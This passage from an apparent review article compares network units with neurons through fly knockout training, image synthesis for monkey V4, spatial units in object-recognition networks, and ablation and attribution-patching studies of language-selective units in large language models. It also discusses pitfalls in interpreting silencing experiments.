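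*FlyHack* (2026) tests how much a conclusion about this network's mechanism changes when an investigator uses a different comparison model, intervention, description of the circuit or member of the ensemble. It reports both failed and successful predictions, which were set out before the analyses were run, although without an outside timestamp. The choice of ensemble member matters because, as the three T4c groups show, a mechanism inferred from one well-trained network could have been backwards.

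### Silencing the same cells in flies and in a network

Another way to pair model units with neurons is to damage the animal and the network in the same way. In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) did this for cells that carry visual signals from the fly's optic lobe to its central brain. They genetically silenced one of 23 cell types at a time in male flies, then filmed each male courting a female and recorded his song. The data covered 459 pairs of flies, including controls.

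Their network received a reconstruction of what the male saw over the previous 300 milliseconds and predicted six aspects of his behaviour, such as forward speed and type of song. All the visual information had to pass through a layer of 23 units, one for each cell type. The assignment of units to cell types was arbitrary at first. During training on males that lacked a given cell type, the researchers set the corresponding unit to zero. To predict those males' behaviour without that unit, the network had to give the unit the role that the missing cells normally play. Cowley and colleagues call this *knockout training*. In simulations where they knew the right answer, it recovered the role of each cell type whose loss changed behaviour.

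Cowley and colleagues tested the match with calcium imaging of five of the cell types in males that watched artificial stimuli and a simulated female. The network had learned from behaviour alone, and they predicted each cell type's responses using only the unit assigned to it in advance. For the simulated female, the network explained about 35% of the variance after noise correction (a correlation of 0.59). Networks of the same design did worse when trained without knockout or with units silenced at random, and an untrained network did worse still.

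The networks trained without knockout are the most useful comparison, because their pairing of units with cell types is arbitrary. They still predicted the recordings better than the untrained network did. Many units respond to the female's size or position, so even the wrong unit can resemble a cell type fairly well. Only the improvement from knockout training supports the specific pairing.

When the researchers instead fitted a linear mapping from all 23 units to each cell type, the variance explained on held-out data rose to about 65%. The layer contained much more information about the cells than the assigned units did. Some of the gap may come from the recordings, since a fly held in place under a microscope is in a different state from one chasing a female. But some probably arises because training put part of a cell type's signal into other units.

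Knockout training can reveal little about cells whose loss has no visible effect, and silencing each of the five recorded cell types clearly changed courtship. For their later analyses, Cowley and colleagues chose, from ten networks with different starting weights, the one that best predicted both behaviour and neural responses, so the recordings can't count as an independent test of that network.

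The later analyses suggested that most of the cell types take part in several behaviours and respond to several features of the female. If so, the cell types should share inputs and targets. A connectome not used in training supports this. About 60% of the neuron types that send signals to these cells connect to at least two of the cell types, as do about 56% of the neuron types that receive signals from them. This is a genuine but weak test, because many theories of a densely connected brain would predict the same result. The connectome also came from a female, while the behaviours being modelled were male. Researchers have since mapped the male nervous system, so they can now repeat the check in males.

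### Images made to drive neurons

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, tested the same cells with new stimuli. They recorded from V4 in three monkeys and modeled each recording site using the internal activity of AlexNet. They then used the models to design new images. Some were meant to drive one site above the highest rate that natural images had produced, and others to excite one site while keeping the rest of the recorded population quiet.

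When the monkeys saw the images, most sites fired above their natural range. The second goal was harder, and the researchers achieved only partial control over sites with overlapping receptive fields. This is still a tougher test than predicting responses to another batch of photographs, because the program searches for images with the most extreme predicted response and so tends to find any pattern that the model wrongly predicts will excite the neurons. A model with serious errors should fail when those images are tested on real neurons.

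This success is little evidence about individual units, however, because each model combined the activity of many AlexNet units. Rotating a layer could change every unit and leave the images the same. An investigator can use synthesised images to confirm that a network contains the information needed to predict a neuron, but to test a one-to-one match, they would have to design the images from the matched unit alone.

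*How well do models of visual cortex generalize* later reused the V4 recordings to test how well other models, fitted to ordinary pictures, generalize to the synthetic ones. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* adds a strict null comparison. The researchers started from the image that a model predicted would excite a neuron most, then synthesised different images that should excite it too. As controls, they changed the best image in random directions, by less than the synthesised images differed from it. The controls produced only 55% of the response to the synthesised images, so the model had captured which changes matter to the neuron, not just how close an image is to the best one. The effect was clear across the population, but after correction for multiple tests it was significant in only 21% of individual neurons.

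Other experiments, including those of Wang and Ponce and those in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, use the neuron's own firing to guide the synthesis. This search does not rely on a model of the neuron, so a wrong model cannot mislead it, but the result does not test a model either. The synthesized images can still be good held-out stimuli, because an investigator who believes that a unit matches a neuron can check whether they also excite the unit. *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* applies image synthesis to people, using brain scans, which cannot isolate a single neuron.

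### What fixed the pairing

The four approaches protect against different mistakes:

| Study | What was new to the network | What paired units with cells | What could still produce a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | Interneurons from other retinas, and a new stimulus | The highest correlation | A large search scored on the same recordings |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | All neural recordings | The measured wiring | Wiring alone, or choices guided by known results |
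| Cowley and colleagues | Recordings from five cell types | Silencing the same type in both | Features of the female that many units share |
| Bashivan and colleagues | Synthetic images | Nothing, since each model combined many units | Any network with the same information |

Wiring and silencing fix which unit is paired with which neuron before anyone compares responses, so no search for the best match inflates the score. They also remove the freedom to rotate the units. In the earlier example, a rotation mixed a brightness unit with a size unit. The mixed units would need different connections, which would not match the measured wiring diagram. Silencing one of them would remove part of both signals, so the network would no longer behave like an animal that has lost only one signal.

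A network's wiring constrains its units' responses more when connections are few. Lappalainen and colleagues showed this with small networks that classified handwritten digits. They trained a new network with the same pattern of connections as the original, but without giving it the original's connection strengths, then compared matching units. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections were present and 0.38 when 80% were. When they also supplied noisy estimates of the strengths, the median correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

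For most large models, researchers cannot use either wiring or matched silencing to check a match with neurons. They know every connection in a language model but have no wiring diagram of the human language areas to compare it with. Many of the model's layers also connect every unit to every unit in the next layer, and a pattern of connections is least informative in that case. Matched silencing would require recordings of how people speak after losing one cell type, which nobody can ethically produce.

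For these models, investigators have to search for a matching unit and neuron. They should choose the pair and publish the predicted responses to a new kind of stimulus before recording the test data, preferably in another laboratory. The prospects are better for networks that model the mouse, because experimenters can already silence chosen cell types in mice and could use the results for knockout training.

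## Testing whether the network uses the variable

A unit can match a neuron on new cells and new stimuli without affecting what the network does. The unit may be *tuned* to a variable, and the variable may also be *decodable*, meaning that an outside observer could work it out from the activity of the unit's layer. Neither fact shows that the network *uses* the variable, which requires that the network's output would change if the layer signalled a different value.

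### A variable that the output ignores

Suppose a network has to report the size s of an object, whatever its brightness b. Two hidden units compute

A = s + 3b,
B = s − 3b,

and the output is (A + B) / 2, which equals s. If size and brightness vary independently and by equal amounts, the activity of each unit has a correlation of 0.95 with brightness (negative for B) and only 0.32 with size. A physiologist would call both of them brightness units. An observer could also decode brightness perfectly, as (A − B) / 6. But the output ignores brightness, because the two contributions cancel.

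| Size | Brightness | A | B | Output | Output with B silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | −4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The last column shows that ablation can mislead too. The network uses unit B but not brightness, the variable to which B is tuned. Silencing B makes the output rise with brightness, which could lead an investigator to conclude that the network uses brightness. A better test changes the variable itself in both units. Raising brightness by 1 adds 3 to A and subtracts 3 from B, which leaves the output unchanged. Raising size by 1 adds 1 to each unit and to the output.

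Real networks also carry information they may not need. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that encoded linguistic properties their training task did not require. It also cites other experiments in which decoding accuracy did not reliably indicate how much a property mattered to the model's behaviour.

### Spatial units in networks that recognise objects

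Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for place cells and similar cells in networks that had never had to navigate. They built a virtual laboratory room and moved a camera around a square area of its floor on a 17 × 17 grid. At each of the 289 locations the camera took 24 views, 15° apart, giving 6,936 images. They showed these images to three networks trained to recognise objects (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer) and to untrained versions of the same networks.

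They then fitted linear decoders that used a layer's activity to estimate the camera's location, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall. Even when they fitted the decoders on only 30% of the locations and tested them on the rest, every network, including the untrained ones, did better than random guesses or a fixed guess in the middle of the range. The untrained VGG-16 was less accurate than the trained one.

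Luo and colleagues also classified the units, using measures from research on animals:

| Type of unit | Measure |
|---|---|
| Place | The number of firing fields that cover between 10 pixels of the activity map and half the area, and the peak activity in each |
| Direction | The length of the average of 24 arrows, one for each heading, each as long as the unit's average activity at that heading |
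| Border | A score above 0.5 when activity within three grid steps of a wall is compared with activity in the middle |

If a unit responds equally at every heading, its 24 arrows cancel and their average has zero length. The methods section gives no minimum length for a direction unit. The paper shows the share of each type in pie charts but gives no numbers in the text. Luo and colleagues write that many units met the criteria at every depth of VGG-16, and that most units had mixed tuning, often to both place and direction. The untrained networks also contained such units.

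To test whether these units mattered, Luo and colleagues removed those that scored highest on each measure and trained new decoders on the rest. The error barely changed, even when they removed a large proportion of the units, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoders increased the error more, but new decoders could still recover the variables. They concluded that spatial cell types are superfluous to spatial cognition.

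### What retraining the decoder hides

Suppose each of 1,000 units carries position plus independent noise of equal variance. The best linear decoder leaves about 0.1% of the variance in position unexplained. If an investigator silences half the units, a newly trained decoder leaves only 0.2% unexplained, but the original decoder leaves about 25% because its estimates shrink by half.

Retraining the decoder without the excluded units tests whether the remaining units carry the same information. The later layers of a network are more like the original decoder, because their weights stay fixed after training. In a short conference version, Luo and colleagues call the exclusion a "lesion", but silencing units inside a working network could have done far more damage.

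Neither decoder is part of the network, whose own output is a list of object categories. Luo and colleagues did not test whether silencing the spatial units changed that output. Knowing the camera's position probably helps little in recognizing objects, so the network may not use position even though it can be decoded. That would tell us little about place cells in an animal that has to find its way. Nayebi and colleagues came closer to a relevant test when they silenced units in networks that were tracking position.

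The journal eLife called the findings of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* "important" but the evidence "incomplete". In the published reviews, one reviewer objected that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is neither surprising nor a measure of spatial cognition. The reviewer wrote that to justify the claim, the researchers would have to silence the network's tuned units while it performed a task such as navigation. The reviewer also doubted that the units were much like the brain's cells, because the direction units varied strongly with location, which most head-direction cells hardly do, and the border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle.

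Another reviewer pointed out that these cell types keep their tuning in the dark, whereas units driven only by images would lose it. The walls of the virtual room also looked different from one another, which may have made location unusually easy to read from the images. A third reviewer asked about grid cells, which the study left out, and argued that a spatial error signal had turned the networks into navigation systems. That argument seems mistaken, because only the decoders learned from spatial errors.

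Luo and colleagues replied that they meant the study as a cautionary tale, not as a model of the brain. They offered networks without spatial training as a null hypothesis for claims about special cell types. They planned to blur the images to match rodent vision, vary the room and test how the units respond when the environment changes. None of these experiments would silence units in a navigating network, and eLife lists the paper as not revised.

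The null comparison shows that finding place-like units in a network is weak evidence that the network learned to navigate. To extend the argument to the brain, researchers would need to show that recorded cells are no more sharply or reliably tuned than these units.

### Designing an intervention

Conv5-144, the AlexNet unit that may help distinguish dog breeds with pointed ears, is a good candidate for testing. If it does help, silencing the unit and its copies at other image positions should make AlexNet confuse those breeds more often but hardly affect its recognition of ping-pong balls. The investigator should write down both predictions before running the test.

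Overall accuracy is too crude a measure of the effect of silencing a unit. Suppose a network recognises 1,000 equally common categories, and silencing a unit reduces its accuracy on only one of them, from 80% to zero. Overall accuracy would fall by just 0.08 percentage points.

The investigator should compare the result with the effect of silencing random units from the same layer whose activity has a similar average and spread. Otherwise, silencing the selected units may do more damage only because they are more active. If two units have equal outgoing weights, setting an activity of 10 to zero changes the next layer's input ten times as much as setting an activity of 1 to zero. Holding each unit at its average activity disrupts the network less than setting it to zero, because it removes the unit's information but keeps its usual contribution.

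Shifting the variable is a more specific test than removing it. The investigator could show AlexNet a dog with floppy ears and set Conv5-144 to the activity it usually has for pointed ears. The output should then move towards breeds with pointed ears. If many units carry the variable, the investigator must shift them all together, as in the example of size and brightness. The investigator should not retrain anything between the intervention and the measurement.

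A 2018 study of class-selective units by Ari Morcos and colleagues is part of the evidence that strong tuning is a poor guide to importance. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty in support of this finding. Lindsay suggests that neuroscientists came to emphasise single-cell tuning partly because for a long time they could record only one neuron at a time. The finding is still a reason for caution about tuning, but it does not mean that selective units are useless. Hu and colleagues also cite 2020 work by Bau and colleagues, who found units with recognisable meanings and changed the network's behaviour by manipulating them.

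### Language-selective units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain imaging, called a *localizer*, to choose which units of a language model to silence. To find a person's language areas, researchers scan the person's brain while they read sentences and lists of non-words, then select the voxels that respond more to the sentences.

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same contrast to 18 language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded the activity at the output of every transformer block, the repeated section from which these models are built. They used a t-test to rank the units by how reliably each responded more to sentences than to non-words. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 131,072 units at these outputs, and they selected up to the top 1% of them.

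They silenced these units in ten of the models, which had up to 13 billion weights. As a control, they silenced three equally large random sets drawn from the remaining units. They tested the models on two sets of grammar problems and a broader set of language tasks. Averaging their published scores over the tests and models gives:

| Share of units silenced | Language-selective units | Random units |
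|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 73 |
| 0.125% | 61 | 73 |
| 0.25% | 56 | 73 |
| 0.5% | 48 | 73 |
| 1% | 45 | 71 |

The size of the effect varied between models. Silencing 46 units in Gemma-2B lowered its average score from 70 to 45, whereas silencing the same share of units in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by less than two points. With 1% of its units silenced, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but it completed the sentence correctly when random units were silenced instead.

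The selected units clearly matter more than random ones, but the experiment does not show that they are specific to language. The random units were not matched for activity, so part of the difference may come from how much each ablation disturbed the network. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the damaged models could not do any task presented in words. People with damage confined to the language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason. The silenced units may therefore support a language system that every other task depends on, or the ablation may have damaged the models generally.

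The comparison with the brain used imaging rather than recordings of single neurons, so it did not match units to individual neurons. Like the human language areas, the selected units responded most to sentences and much less to equations and computer code. They also predicted scans of the language areas better than random units did, but this advantage was no longer significant when the linear mapping used 0.5% or more of the units.

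Localizers for other abilities gave mixed results. One compared hard and easy arithmetic, and another compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Silencing the selected units had the expected effect in three of ten models for arithmetic and four of ten for social reasoning.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated these tests on 16 models with 3 to 90 billion weights, five of which also process images. In addition to silencing random units as a control, they also silenced the least active units. Silencing the most active 1% was not significantly more harmful than either control. On one set of mathematics problems, silencing the least active units did the most damage. Silencing the units selected with arithmetic also impaired social reasoning more than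 silencing the units selected with stories about beliefs.

One possible reason is that the output of a transformer block can be negative. If the "least active" units included strongly negative ones, setting them to zero would have disturbed the network a lot. Matching the controls for the size of the change would test this. Whatever the reason, a stronger response to a task did not identify the units the task depended on.

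### Selecting units by their effect on the output

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead selected units by their estimated effect on the answer. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had a slightly altered version with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each unit, they estimated

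importance ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a,

where a and a′ are the unit's activity in the original and altered problems. L measures how strongly the model favours one answer over the other, and ∂L/∂a is how much L changes with the unit's activity. This method, *attribution patching*, approximates the effect of replacing a with a′ without having to run the model again for every unit.

Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of units for each task and tested them on every other task by replacing the units' activity with the activity they had in the altered version of the problem.

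| Domain of the replaced units | Fall in accuracy, other tasks in the domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is much better evidence of specific use than the localizer studies provide. Units that matter for another task are a stricter control than random units, because they also influence the model's output. Han and colleagues got similar results when they set the units to zero or to their average activity. When the language units were replaced, the models made grammatical errors but could mostly still reason, unlike the models that AlKhamissi and colleagues damaged. The two studies chose their units differently and from different parts of the model, so either difference could explain the contrast.

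Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so units that respond to words about people could be mistaken for units for social reasoning. Han and colleagues found that similarity in meaning did not fully explain the overlap between tasks. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those three from each other. The study included no brain recordings and took its four domains from earlier imaging research, so it shows that models and brains group tasks in similar ways, but not that their units and neurons respond alike.

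Attribution patching scores each unit separately, which can mislead when contributions cancel. In the earlier example, raising brightness from 1 to 2 gives unit A a score of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and unit B a score of −1.5. Both look important, although the output does not change. Replacing the selected units together, as Han and colleagues did, is therefore a necessary check.

The choice of importance measure can also change the conclusion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested for separate English and Chinese units in 17 models. Silencing the Chinese-selective units harmed Chinese significantly more than English in every model, but silencing the English-selective units reliably harmed English more in only five. The only finding that held across importance measures was that most models contain some language-specific structure. Which language that structure served, and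 how selectively, depended on the measure.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) silences weights instead of units. Setting the most important 1% of the weights shared between languages to zero made next-word prediction worse by several orders of magnitude. Silencing language-specific weights did more selective harm. This method can help separate shared from language-specific processing, but it does not show what any unit represents.

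### What an intervention licenses

If changing a unit changes the output, the unit is *causally relevant* to the behaviour under the conditions tested. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from the unit's *causal role*, the operation it performs. Several roles may predict the same impairment. For example, silencing a unit might impair arithmetic because the unit stores a digit, carries it to a later layer or keeps the activity there within its normal range. To tell these roles apart, the investigator has to predict, for each one, which quantities later in the network should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same.

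Damaging a component can also make it seem more important than it is. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The temporary silencing seems to disrupt other areas that can function without the region once they have adjusted. Ablating part of a network could likewise disrupt later layers by giving them activity they never received in training.

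A unit can have a role even if silencing it does little, because other parts of the network may compensate. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which later parts of a language model partly compensated for a silenced component, by an amount that depended on the input. They also cite recordings from mice preparing a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced a motor area in one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay preceding the movement. Either side could restore the other, so silencing only one would have hidden its contribution. Before ruling out a matched unit that seems unnecessary, an investigator should therefore silence it together with other units that have similar tuning.
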